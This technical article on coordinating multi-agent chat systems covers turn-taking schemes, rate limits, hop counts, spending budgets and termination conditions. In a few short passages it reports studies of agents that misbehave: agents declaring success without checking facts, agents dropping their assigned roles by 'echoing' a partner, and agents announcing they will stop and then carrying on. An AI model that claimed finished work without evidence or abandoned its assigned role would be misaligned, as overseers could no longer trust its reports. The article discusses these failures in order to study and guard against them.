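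Microsoft (2026) describes its newer Agent Framework as AutoGen's successor. AutoGen still receives bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Agent Framework keeps the group chat and lets developers choose a round-robin, function-based or agent-based manager.

Two samples in Microsoft's documentation for the new group chat show how a manager can select an agent unnecessarily. In one, a copywriter and a reviewer take turns improving a slogan. The reviewer approves it on the fourth turn, but round-robin selection gives the copywriter a fifth turn, and it thanks the reviewer and repeats the slogan. Only a cap of five turns prevents the reviewer from answering. In the other sample, a function selects a researcher until the researcher writes "I have finished", and then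 selects a writer. The researcher's instructions don't mention this phrase, so the function may select the researcher every time. If the writer does get a turn, the function selects the researcher again afterwards.

### Bidding for the turn

In bidding, each agent scores its own need to speak next. Swarms, an open-source agent framework, has a group chat that works this way. On each turn, the software sends the whole conversation to all the agents and requires each to return a score from 0 to 1 and the message it would post. The prompt instructs agents to give low scores to filler agreement or repeated points, and scores near 1 to urgent or decisive responses.

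The software ignores empty messages and subtracts a penalty from the scores of agents that spoke recently. It then posts the message with the highest remaining score if that score is above a threshold. The other drafts never enter the conversation. If no score is above the threshold, bidding selects nobody and the conversation ends. The conversation also ends when it reaches a maximum number of messages.

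In Swarms' example, the threshold is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.3, so an agent that has just spoken needs a score above 0.9 to speak again. This encourages rotation but can end a conversation too early. If the last speaker scores an important correction at 0.85 and every other agent scores below 0.6, the software posts nothing and the conversation ends.

The penalty also doesn't stop two agents from taking turns indefinitely, because by default it applies only to the most recent speaker. Each agent can keep replying with scores just above 0.6. If the developer extends the penalty to the last two speakers, both agents will need scores above 0.9 to continue.

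Swarms suggests a way to estimate how long a conversation will last. Suppose some agent's bid succeeds with a fixed probability q on each turn, and the cap is M messages, including the original request. The expected number of messages is then (1 − q^M)/(1 − q). With a cap of 12, this gives about 4.7 messages if q is 0.8 and 9.2 if q is 0.95. Here q has the same role as the reproduction number, but it can't exceed 1 because the software posts at most one message per turn.

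Bidding works only if the agents' scores are comparable. An agent whose model habitually gives high scores will win turns from agents that score more carefully. The software also treats a failed model call as a silent bid, so a broken agent looks like one with nothing to say, although Swarms logs a warning if every agent is silent on the first turn.

### Handing the task to a named agent

In a handoff, the agent working on a task decides which agent should take over. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) explains how this works in Agent Framework. The developer declares which agents may hand over to which others, and the software gives each agent a tool for every permitted transfer. When an agent calls one, the other agent receives the shared transcript and takes over the task. If the agent finishes its turn without calling a handoff tool, control normally returns to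 the person, so a polite closing message doesn't trigger another agent.

Microsoft's example is an online shop with agents for triage, orders, returns and fraud. Triage can pass a customer to orders or returns, and those two agents can pass the customer to each other or back to triage. Returns can also pass the customer to fraud, which can't pass the customer on. The developer has allowed 7 of the 12 possible transfers between the four agents.

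The typical failure is that agents keep passing a task around without completing it. A case in the shop could change hands at most twice without the routes back to triage and between orders and returns. But those routes are useful when a customer who asked for a refund decides to accept a replacement. If the developer declares no routes, the Python version lets every agent hand over to every other, whereas the .NET version requires the developer to declare each route.

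A homework-help sample in Microsoft's handoff documentation could produce such a loop. Its triage agent must always hand questions to another agent. The history and math tutors answer only questions on their own subjects and can send other questions back to triage. A geography question fits neither tutor, so it could keep circulating. The software also omits handoff calls from the messages it shares among agents, so the shared transcript may not show that the question has already been passed around.

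Agent Framework has an experimental autonomous mode that doesn't wait for a person to respond. When an agent replies without handing over to another agent, the software sends it a message telling it to continue. Developers can limit how many turns each agent takes this way.

### An orchestrator that assigns all the work

An orchestrator decides which agent acts next and what each agent should do. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes Agent Framework's version, called Magentic, in which a manager agent turns the request into a plan and assigns work to specialist agents. The manager checks their progress after each round, revises the plan if they stall, and combines their results into a final answer when the work is done. In Microsoft's example, which compares the energy use of three AI models, the manager has a researcher agent find the figures and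 then gives the calculations to a coding agent.

The specialists don't assign work to one another, so they can't start a loop among themselves. They could reject assignments from anyone but the orchestrator, if they can recognize forged ones. The main risk is that the orchestrator misjudges their progress. If it wrongly decides that the researcher's figures are incomplete, it may keep requesting them, and the team will produce plans and reports without reaching an answer. Agent Framework lets developers cap the number of rounds, stalls and restarts.

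### One request, three ways

Suppose a person asks four agents in a shared channel whether version 2.3 of a product can ship on Friday. The testing agent needs to report its results, and then the release agent needs to confirm the date. The documentation and support agents have nothing useful to add.

With broadcast, all four agents answer, which takes four model calls and produces four messages. If each agent also answers every message from the others, each message triggers three more, bringing the total to 16 calls and 16 messages after two rounds, and 52 of each after three.

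When a model acts as manager, one call selects the testing agent and a second produces its answer. Two more calls do the same for the release agent, and a fifth ends the conversation. This assumes the manager can end the conversation, as an agent manager can in Agent Framework. AutoGen's selector relies on a separate termination condition.

With bidding, all four agents bid for the first turn, and the testing agent wins. All four bid again, and the release agent wins. In the third round, no bid scores high enough. The three rounds take 12 calls to post two messages, and the agents may have written up to ten more messages that nobody reads.

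| Method | Model calls | Posted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, agents answer only the person | 4 | 4 |
| Broadcast, agents also answer one another, after two rounds | 16 | 16 |
| Model as manager | 5 | 2 |
| Bidding | 12 | 2 |

In general, a manager needs 2m + 1 calls to produce m messages, while bidding among n agents needs n(m + 1). With 20 agents, the same two messages would still take five calls with a manager but 60 with bidding. Every bidder also reads the whole history, so the chain of 100 turns that used 990,000 input tokens with one reader per turn would use about 3.96 million with four bidders.

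Bidding can still be worth the extra work when agents have private information. If a customer has just reported a crash to the support agent, a manager that sees only the transcript and the agents' descriptions may never select that agent, but the support agent can take the crash into account in its bid.

Developers can reduce the computation these decisions require by separating them from writing. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) explains that the agent in *Time to Talk* (2025) has a scheduler that decides whether to speak and a generator that writes the message. If bidding worked this way, only the winner would need to write a full message. Developers can also check less often. MUCA, an earlier system described in *GroupGPT* (2026), calls a model every three messages to decide whether to intervene. This cuts the number of checks by two-thirds, but the agent may respond up to two messages late.

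### How well models judge when to speak

Agents that bid for turns, or that may reply without being mentioned, must be able to judge when to speak. Most available tests put one agent in a conversation among people, so they give only indirect evidence about agents that answer one another.

Wang and colleagues tested when models would post a prepared message in a group chat, and the models often posted too early. The test drew on 89 people who had chatted in small groups and then written messages that an AI agent could usefully have added. For each message, participants marked the best point to post it and the range of points they would have accepted. The models' choices matched at least one participant's best point 57.8% of the time when they could read the finished conversation, but only 19.0% of the time when they had to decide live, after each message. About half of the live choices fell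 within at least one participant's acceptable range, and 1.0% came after every range had closed.

People also found the live task difficult. Outsiders who attempted it matched a best point 23.7% of the time and posted too early 39.7% of the time, somewhat less often than the models. The participants themselves agreed unanimously on the best point for only 30% of the messages, so no model could have satisfied everyone. The best model configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, beat the outsiders with 32.8%. Letting the models see the next five messages raised their average only to 22.4%, which suggests a short delay before each decision wouldn't help much.

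Other studies found the opposite error. *Speak for Me* (2026) tested agents that represent an absent person in a meeting and found that their main failure was "silent abstention". Giving the model more of the raw transcript didn't solve the problem, but keeping an explicit, structured record of the meeting's state reduced it.

The models that Nama and colleagues trained to interrupt less also stayed silent too often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its choices, and gave different weights to interruptions and missed turns. This lowered the share of missed turns from about half to between 19% and 22%. Mention gating would have missed far more turns in these conversations, because nobody addressed the agent by name in 86.2% of the cases where it should have spoken. The conversations were synthetic, so that percentage may be different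 in real chats.

The direction of the error probably depends on the task. Wang and colleagues gave the models a finished message, so the models only had to choose when to post it. An agent representing someone in a meeting first has to notice an opportunity to contribute, which makes silence more likely. Incentives may matter too. In *Time to Talk*, an agent played Mafia, a game of hidden roles, with people in a group chat. Players had a reason to hold back, since talkative players were more likely to be voted out. Only 59.6% of the human players could identify the agent afterwards, which the paper interprets as a sign that the timing of its messages was fairly human-like.

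Some researchers try to improve timing by having agents think privately before they speak. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) compares agents that speak in an assigned order with agents that evaluate the conversation and then decide whether they are willing to contribute. *Beyond What to Say* concludes from earlier studies that general language ability doesn't reliably produce appropriate silence, so developers have to model or train it.

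When the goal is to prevent loops, speaking too often is a more serious error than missing a chance to speak. Relevance was the models' usual reason for posting in the test by Wang and colleagues, but each message in a reply chain is usually relevant to the one before. Training an agent to miss fewer opportunities to speak may also make it answer more messages that need no reply. A bidding system still needs a cap on messages, even if its agents score their bids sensibly.

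### Coordinating through records instead of chat

Agents can also work together without sending one another messages. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that help develop MewDesign, a commercial AI design product. The agents coordinate through GitHub, where programmers keep their code, tasks and reviews. One agent plans changes, another writes the code and a third reviews it. A fourth releases test versions, and the fifth updates the records after people release a version to customers.

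Each agent starts only when the records meet a particular condition. For example, the release agent starts when the review of the current code has no unresolved findings and no other test release is under way. It claims the task with a temporary marker called a lease, reloads the plan, code and test results, and looks for reasons to stop, such as a change made since a person approved the code. If it finds none, it releases the test version, checks that this version is running and records the result. A thank-you comment doesn't meet any agent's starting condition, so it doesn't trigger a reply.

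Pang and colleagues also advise against creating separate agents for responsibilities that have the same trigger, information, permissions, checks and stopping conditions. Merging these roles leaves fewer agents that can trigger one another.

The evidence comes from 50 records that the agents created during just over two days in July 2026, covering 26 tasks and proposed code changes. Five proposed changes reached the stage before a test release; three went ahead and two stopped. In one case, someone changed the code after a person had approved it and the tests had passed. The review agent stopped the process instead of relying on the old test results.

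These results show that the method can work at one company. The researchers didn't compare it with agents that chat or deliberately interrupt the agents to see whether they recovered. The researchers all work for MewDesign, and the system's main designer carried out the audit. The audit counted only what the agents recorded, so it can't show how often they started unnecessarily. The lease doesn't fully prevent duplicate work, since two agents may claim a task at almost the same moment.

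Records can produce loops too. Suppose the reviewing agent reports a fault and the coding agent fixes the code. The change makes the review out of date, so the reviewer starts again. If the two agents have incompatible standards, they may repeat this indefinitely, like the agents that keep correcting each other's dates. At MewDesign, a person must approve the exact version before a test release, so the loop couldn't release code by itself, but it could still run up a large bill.

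Pang and colleagues accept that agents should talk when the task is negotiation. For example, two agents may represent people who want to meet at different times. Each offer depends on the answer to the last one, so exchanging offers through a shared record would still be a conversation. The agents can negotiate in chat, with a cap on the number of rounds, and enter the agreed time in a shared calendar. Other agents can then look up the time without asking anyone.

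## Rate limits, cooldowns and budgets

Agents that work together have to be able to trigger each other, so addressing rules and routing can't rule out a long exchange between them. Limits on quantity apply regardless of what the messages contain. A rate limit caps the number of events within a period, and a cooldown blocks further turns for a while after the agents exceed that cap. A budget caps total use, such as turns, tokens or money, and doesn't refill over time.

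### OpenClaw's limit on pairs of bots

By default, OpenClaw lets two bots exchange 20 events in 60 seconds. If they exceed that number, the software suppresses turns between them for the next 60 seconds. Messages in both directions count towards the same total. This pseudocode shows one way to implement the rule:

```
when bot S's message reaches bot R in conversation C:
    key = (account, C, the pair {S, R} in either order)
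    if now < blocked_until[key]:
        drop the message and exit
    delete times older than 60 seconds from recent[key]
    add now to recent[key]
    if recent[key] holds more than 20 times:
        blocked_until[key] = now + 60 seconds
        drop the message
    otherwise:
        start R's turn
```

The window slides, so the software always looks back over the last 60 seconds. A simpler counter that reset at the start of each minute would allow 20 events just before the reset and 20 just after it.

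An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation gave the same three values but listed only Discord, Slack, Matrix and Google Chat. The limit now also covers Mattermost, Telegram and Feishu, a workplace chat service. Operators can change the values for all platforms at once and, on most platforms, for a single platform, account or room. The most specific setting takes precedence.

### What the pair limit allows

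The figures here are inferred from the documented rule, not measured. Two agents that together post one message every three seconds stay exactly at the limit and can exchange 28,800 messages a day. If each turn reads the last 20 messages of 200 tokens without caching, the bill is about $430 a day at the Sonnet prices used earlier.

The limit is much more effective against a faster exchange. Two agents that reply to each other every second reach it at the 21st message. The software drops that message, so the recipient doesn't answer and the chain ends. It doesn't resume after the cooldown unless a person, a timer or another agent restarts it. Even if it were restarted after every cooldown, the pair would send only about 21,600 messages a day, fewer than the pair that posts every three seconds.

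Agents that take more than three seconds to reply, as they often do when using tools, may therefore never reach the limit. The nine-day conversation that Shapira and colleagues observed used about 60,000 tokens, or under 5 a minute. Unless the messages came in bursts, the agents would never have reached the pair limit. A longer window might not have helped either. If messages averaged 200 tokens, the agents exchanged about 33 a day, so a limit of 100 a day would also have missed them. At that rate, a budget of 100 messages for the whole conversation would have ended it on the fourth day.

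A per-pair limit allows more messages in larger groups. Suppose, under mention gating, agent A always mentions B, B mentions C and C mentions A. Each pair accounts for only a third of the messages, so the three agents can post 60 messages a minute, or 86,400 a day, without exceeding any pair's limit. A room of five agents without mention gating has ten pairs and can post up to 200 messages a minute.

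The way OpenClaw counts messages may raise these figures further. It applies the limit when it handles an incoming message. If two agents run on separate installations, each installation handles only the other agent's messages, so the pair could probably exchange up to 40 messages a minute before either count exceeded 20. A pair that moves to another channel also starts a new count. On Telegram, though, one count covers all the topics in a forum chat, so changing topic doesn't reset the count.

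### What to count

A limit can apply to one agent, a pair of agents, a channel, an account, or everything that follows from one request. This choice determines which loops the limit can stop and what else it blocks.

| Limit applies to | What can get past it | What it may block by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Many agents that each stay under their own limit | People's requests to a busy agent |
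| A pair | Slow exchanges, and loops through three or more agents | Rapid cooperation between two agents |
| A channel | A loop that crosses into another channel | All the other agents in the room |
| An originating request | Messages that lose their link to the request | Long tasks that need many turns |
| An account | Anything until the shared allowance runs out | Unrelated work on the same account |

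A limit on one agent is the easiest to enforce, because the agent's own software can do the counting. A channel limit needs a count that every agent's software can read and update, and agents with different owners usually don't have one. An account limit is a useful last resort. Ratliff's agents, for example, eventually stopped when their prepaid credit ran out.

A limit for each originating request suits reply chains best, because every turn counts towards one total, no matter which agents take part or how slowly they answer. OpenClaw's group coordinator, for example, ties its caps on rounds and turns to the message that started the exchange. It counts turns instead of posts because one turn may produce several posts. When no single program starts all the turns, the messages have to carry the count.

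### Counts that travel with a message

Email has for decades used counts that travel with the message. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) specifies the basic protocol mail servers use to pass on messages. According to *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997), each server that relays a message adds a `Received` line to its header. Another server can count these lines and refuse a message that has too many.

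The maximum varies. Bernstein reports that operators of sendmail, a common mail server, typically set it at 25, while qmail sets it at 100. Axway and Cisco describe mail products that also use 100. A low maximum can reject genuine mail. Dukhovni's mailing-list reply *suspected mail loop - Not* (2023) discusses a message from IBM that looked like a loop but had really passed through 29 servers.

A hop limit caps the length of a chain but not the number of branches. Bernstein gives the example of a user who has three email accounts and forwards each one to the other two. With a limit of 50 hops, someone who writes to one account could receive about 10^15 failure notices. In the room where five agents answer every message except their own, a limit of five hops would still allow 1,705 messages after one "good morning".

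Internet telephony had this problem too, because a server can forward one call request to several addresses. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes two servers that each forward every request to two addresses on the other. Under the recommended limit of 70 hops, one request could grow into about 2^71 requests. When engineers tried a version of this at a test event with a limit of 20 hops, the servers flooded one another with requests for several hours. The researchers estimated that the test would have taken almost ten days to finish. Some servers rebooted during the test and then rejoined the loop.

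One remedy is to record each message's path. In Bernstein's mail software, a program that forwards messages adds its own address in a `Delivered-To` line and refuses any message that already contains that line. Sparks and colleagues calculate that a similar check would have reduced their two-server case to 14 messages. But if ten addresses all forward to one another, a request can visit many of them before it returns to any, and the total still reaches almost 10 million messages. Path records also suit agents poorly, because when one agent asks another a question, the check would block the answer from returning to the first agent.

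Sparks and colleagues therefore added a second number to each request. It starts at 60, and a server that forwards the request to several addresses divides the number among them. This caps how many branches can be active at once, but not the total, because a server can reuse a finished branch's share. The researchers considered banning reuse, which would have capped the total as well, but decided against it because they believed it would break existing systems.

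Agents in a shared channel could divide a fixed allowance of turns for each request. Suppose a person's request starts with 30 turns, and each agent that takes a turn uses one and divides the rest of its share among the agents it triggers. If nobody can reuse turns or add to the allowance, the request can cause at most 30 turns, however the replies branch.

### Carrying a count into a new message

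An agent writes a new message instead of forwarding the one it received, and the new message normally has no record of the earlier chain. Axway's email software automatically detects a single message that keeps travelling between servers, but administrators have to write their own rules to catch programs that keep sending each other new messages. Bernstein's software avoids the problem by never answering an ordinary message with a new ordinary message. It may send a failure notice, and it may report a failed notice to an administrator, but it sends nothing in response to that report. This approach would not suit conversational agents, which need to answer messages with new ones.

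Telephone systems have go-betweens that end one call request and start another. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) requires them to copy the hop count from the old request to the new one. Otherwise, each go-between would reset the loop's hop limit.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) Lambda runs a developer's function when an event arrives, such as a message entering a queue. If the function puts its result into the same queue, the result starts the function again. *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that AWS software attaches a count to the event and raises it each time the event leads to another run. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next.

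AWS introduced this protection in July 2023 (AWS, 2023) and reports extending it to all commercial regions on 31 August 2026 (AWS, 2026). It is on by default, but it works only if the function uses a recent version of AWS's programming tools and the loop stays within certain services. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database. Because of such gaps, AWS also recommends alarms for unusual usage and spending.

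A hop count for agents would need similar support. The software around the agent, not the model, would have to read the count from the message that triggered the turn and attach a higher one to anything the agent posts. If one turn answers several messages, the software should use the highest of their counts. The count would also have to stay with work that leaves the channel. For example, if an agent writes a task to a file and a timer later starts another agent on it, the file has to include the count, or counting restarts from zero. Cisco warns of the equivalent mistake in email, where removing the `Received` lines often leads to bad loops.

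Every agent's software would also have to follow the convention, and a malicious participant could send a count of zero. A digital signature could show which software set the count, but not whether the count is accurate. Where messages use the platform's reply function, the receiving software could instead trace the replies back to the last message from a person and count the bot messages in between. This needs no cooperation from the sender, but it fails when an agent mentions the recipient in a new message instead of replying.

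### Token and money budgets

A cap on turns controls spending only loosely, because turns vary widely in cost. A token budget controls it more tightly, but only a money budget accounts for the different prices of input tokens, output tokens and models.

The software can't know the exact price of a call in advance, because it doesn't know how long the answer will be. If it checks the budget only after each call, the last call can exceed it. To prevent this, the software can reserve the highest plausible price before the call:

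r = (input price × estimated input tokens) + (output price × maximum output tokens)

The system makes a call only if the call's provisional charge, r, fits within the budget left after subtracting what it has already spent and what it has reserved for calls still in progress. After the call, it replaces r with the actual charge.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this method on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a budget of $0.02. Three agent frameworks that limited steps or turns exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, and so did two tools that tracked spending but checked it only after each call. Khan's own library, which reserves money before each call, stayed within the budget every time. The runs were almost identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but aren't 30 independent tests. A four-line Python counter that reserved money in the same way did equally well.

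The reservation can still be too low. Some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider charges for but the maximum output setting doesn't limit, so Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning first. The method also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. A cap that the provider enforces doesn't depend on the agent's code, but it can't cover an agent that uses several providers.

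### Sharing a budget between parallel agents

Parallel agents can overspend a shared budget even if each one checks it first. Suppose $1 remains and two agents are each about to make a 60-cent call. Both check the balance before either has recorded its spending, both find enough money, and together they spend $1.20.

Khan reproduced the overspending with three agents that each made a call costing 0.023 cents. A lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, prevented it. So did dividing the money among the agents beforehand. In both cases the software reserved 0.031 cents for each call.

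| Method | Shared budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before the call, record after it | 0.060 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents |
| Lock and reserve | 0.060 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents |
| Divide equally in advance | 0.060 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Divide equally in advance | 0.100 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents |

The smaller budget could have paid for two calls. The lock allowed only one because two reservations would have come to 0.062 cents, which was over the budget. When the budget was split into equal shares of 0.020 cents, no share was large enough for a call.

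OpenClaw's group coordinator solves the same problem for turns by reserving a place for each turn before starting several in parallel. This works within one program. Agents on different machines would each have to get a reservation from a shared service before calling a model.

### Retries and restarts

A budget has to cover all attempts at a task combined. With a limit of $5 per attempt, a task attempted ten times can cost $50. AWS keeps its count with the event, so retries don't reset it. If the queue redelivers a message that Lambda blocked, Lambda blocks it again.

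Restarts cause a similar problem if the software keeps its running total only in memory. OpenClaw's group coordinator keeps its budget in memory and can't resume it after a restart. This is safe as long as the interrupted round ends too. If the software lost the total but kept its queue of unanswered messages, it would work through them with a full budget, and a loop that repeatedly crashed the program would get a new budget each time.

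To avoid this, the software can save each reservation to disk before it makes the call. After a crash, it should treat unfinished reservations as spent, since the provider may have charged for those calls. Khan's library also doesn't return the reservation when a call fails.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases in which agents overran a budget or ran up unexpected costs between 2023 and early 2026. The cases come from public GitHub reports about 21 agent projects. Khan chose projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered some kind of budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. He searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The full catalogue of 110 entries also includes 28 gaps that the projects' developers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline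 cases.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, not just the confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 entries, followed by problems with tracking costs at 22. Growing context and growing storage accounted for 13 each, missing budget features for 12, and delegation to several agents for 11. Provider settings that the software silently discarded and the unexpected cost of images and other media accounted for six each.

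The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned them. It also leaves out closed-source products and has no separate category for reply loops in shared channels. The causes are less certain than the types of case. When a second person classified the entries independently, agreement was 0.84 on the type of case but only 0.44 on the cause, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without the cost-related search terms and found similar reports in 12, although only one person classified those.

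Khan proposes a library for the programming language Rust in which a budget is an object that code can use only once. An agent that delegates work has to split its budget, and can't keep the original or make a copy. Code that lets two agents spend the same money doesn't compile. The library therefore adds a budget in the 12 entries that lacked one, and it prevents the unprotected sharing that Khan associates with the 11 delegation entries. For the other causes, it limits spending but doesn't fix the fault, so a retry loop, for example, would still run until the money was gone.

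None of the 21 projects uses Rust, so they would have to reimplement the idea, and languages such as Python can't enforce it as strictly. The library also works only within one program, so it could not protect a Discord channel where each agent runs on its owner's machine.

### What tight limits cut off

Cautious reservations leave money unused. In Khan's trial with an existing Rust agent framework, an agent had 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only $0.0404. The remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but the library reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, so there was not quite enough left to reserve for one. Having the provider count the input tokens before each call makes the reservation almost exactly right, but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

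Caps on turns also end useful exchanges. Suppose a useful conversation between two agents has a 90% chance of continuing after each message, so the average length is 10 messages. A cap of 20 messages would cut off 12% of these conversations, and a cap of 50 would cut off 0.5%. With 200-token messages, a loop that ran to 50 messages would use about 245,000 input tokens, compared with 38,000 for one that stopped at 20. At the Sonnet prices, the difference is about 60 cents. If loops are rare, the 50-message cap is probably better, as long as something also limits how many loops can start.

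Sparks and colleagues rejected a lower hop limit for telephone servers for a similar reason. A lower limit would have reduced the flood but might also have stopped genuine calls from reaching their destination. AWS lets developers turn off loop detection for functions that call themselves deliberately. Otherwise, a function that fetches a long list one page at a time, by sending itself a message for each next page, would stop after about 16 pages.

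Cooldowns may also drop important messages along with unnecessary ones. If a testing agent and a release agent have just exceeded their pair limit, a report that the new version is failing won't start the release agent's turn. Holding the message until the cooldown ends would preserve the report but also let a loop continue. As a compromise, AWS lets developers send blocked events to a separate queue for later inspection, and warns them not to choose a queue that triggers the same function, since that would create another loop. Agent software could similarly save dropped messages for a person, provided it doesn't announce them in a channel where the announcement would trigger the agents again.

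## Termination conditions and the detection of repetition

A cap on turns or spending ends a conversation at a fixed point, even if the agents finished long before or needed one more message. Other termination conditions test whether the work is done or the agents have stopped making progress. A counter, a keyword search, a model, or a person may determine when the conversation ends.

### Caps and how they count

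Microsoft's *Termination* lists eleven built-in termination conditions in AutoGen, including caps on messages, tokens and seconds. The message cap has no default value, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, so a developer who uses it must choose the number. AG2 has its own caps, described in AG2's *Ending a chat*.

Different settings with the same value can allow conversations of quite different lengths. The table shows how many messages two agents can produce, including the opening one, when each setting is 4 and nobody intervenes.

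| Setting | What it counts | Messages before the chat ends |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen's `MaxMessageTermination` | Every message, including the person's request | 4 |
| AG2's `max_round` | Each time an agent speaks, including the opening message | 4 |
| AG2's `max_turns` | Round trips in which both agents speak | 8 |
| AG2's `max_consecutive_auto_reply`, set on the agent that opens | That agent's automatic replies | 10 |

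AutoGen checks termination conditions only after an agent has finished responding. One response can include a long series of tool calls, so a one-minute time limit doesn't interrupt a ten-minute turn. The message cap doesn't count tool calls and other internal events unless the developer includes them.

AutoGen resets its termination conditions after each run. In Microsoft's example, one agent writes a haiku about the weather in Paris, another criticizes it, and each run stops after three messages. The first run produces the request, a haiku and a criticism. A second run continues the same conversation and produces three more messages. If a program starts a new run whenever the last one stops, the three-message cap doesn't limit the total length of the conversation.

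Developers can combine termination conditions with OR or AND. Suppose one condition is met after 10 messages and another when the critic approves. With OR, the conversation ends as soon as either condition is met. With AND, it ends only once both are met, so the 10-message cap becomes a minimum. An approval in the third message doesn't end the conversation until the tenth, and if the critic never approves, the conversation never ends.

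In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer can set a maximum number of rounds and a termination condition when building a group chat. Microsoft warns that the framework ignores both if the developer supplies a custom orchestrator, which needs its own limits.

### Keywords and tool calls

A text-match condition ends the conversation when a message contains a chosen word, such as TERMINATE. It needs no extra model call and lets an agent stop the conversation as soon as the work is done. In the second run of the haiku example, the critic approved the revised poem, but the only termination condition was the message cap, so the writer took another turn to thank the critic and offer further help. That turn used 279 of the run's 694 input tokens. When Microsoft made the word APPROVE a termination condition, the conversation ended with the approval.

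A termination condition that only searches for a keyword can stop a chat by mistake because it ignores how the agent used the word. One sample manager in Agent Framework's documentation stops the chat when the reviewer's latest message contains "approve", regardless of case. The chat would stop at "Approved for use", but also at "I can't approve this yet" and "I disapprove". The manager also checks who wrote the message, so the copywriter can ask "Do you approve?" without ending the chat.

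The developer also has to add the check to the right agent. In AG2, each agent tests the messages it receives before it replies, so the check has to be on the agent that will receive the keyword, not the one that writes it. Even this may not always work. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer's complaint about AutoGen that "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program".

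A tool call is harder to trigger by accident. In another version of the haiku example, the conversation ends when the critic calls an `approve` tool, so the agents can discuss approval without ending the conversation. The critic may still call the tool too soon or never call it, because a model makes the decision.

### When a model or a person decides

In Microsoft's sample for Agent Framework, a manager agent can end the chat, and a hard limit ends it after four agent messages if the manager hasn't.

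A model may also end the work too early. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often declared success without checking the facts. It recommends that software require evidence from a tool before letting an agent finish. For an agent that repairs a computer system, the evidence might be that the alert has cleared. If a release agent reports that version 2.3 is live, the software could look up which version is running.

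When a termination condition is met, AG2 by default prompts a person to end the chat or continue it. The person can also type `exit` at any input prompt. If nobody is there, the chat presumably waits. This keeps a loop from continuing but also delays useful work, so a developer running agents overnight may turn the prompt off.

AutoGen can connect a termination condition to a stop button, but pressing it doesn't interrupt the agent that is already working.

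### OpenClaw's group rounds

OpenClaw's group coordinator combines hard caps with the agents' own decisions. Operators can set the caps no higher than 4 rounds and 32 turns. According to OpenClaw's *Broadcast groups*, the default is one round with one turn for each agent, so the agents answer the person but not one another.

Every run the coordinator starts uses a turn, even if the agent passes or the run fails. Suppose an operator puts five agents in a room and allows 4 rounds and 20 turns. A person asks a question without mentioning any agent, so all five run. Two answer and three pass by returning `NO_REPLY`, which uses five of the 20 turns.

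An agent can run in the next round only if it answered in the last one or another agent's answer addressed it by name. Suppose five agents run in the first round and two of them answer. If one of those answers addresses a third agent by name, three agents run in the second round. The software gives each of them the other agents' answers and an instruction to reply only if it has something new to add. If all three pass, the exchange ends after 8 turns and two visible answers.

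The caps may end exchanges sooner in larger groups. Eight agents can each run in all four rounds before reaching the 32-turn limit, but 16 agents, the most OpenClaw allows, reach it after two. If too few turns remain for every agent, the order in the configuration file determines which agents run.

Several agents may still give the same answer in the first round, because they don't see one another's answers until the round is over, even if the operator runs them one at a time. In later rounds, the software passes on at most 4,000 characters of each answer and 16,000 in total, so an agent may repeat a point that another agent made in the part that was cut off.

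An agent that adds a full stop to `NO_REPLY` is presumably treated as having answered instead of passed, so it would be eligible for another round.

A restart ends the exchange, and the person's next message starts with a full allowance.

### Why agents fail to end conversations

When an agent says goodbye in a shared channel, its message may trigger a goodbye in return. *The Agentic Deadlock* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents endlessly let each other go first, and attributes it to training on human conversation. The article also notes that a model can state a plan without being bound by it. An agent may announce that it is leaving and then answer the next message, unless software acts on the announcement. The article is a blog post and gives no measurements to support its explanations.

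Long conversations can also make agents lose track of their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents. Most paired a customer with a seller of hotel rooms, cars or business supplies. Each agent had private instructions and a tool for ending the conversation. The software stopped any conversation once both agents had taken 12 turns.

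The researchers looked for echoing, in which an agent abandons its own role and takes on its partner's. In one hotel conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

Echoing rates varied greatly between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on what the agents were buying, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Models that reason before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. GPT-4o judged which conversations contained echoing and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may echo at different rates.

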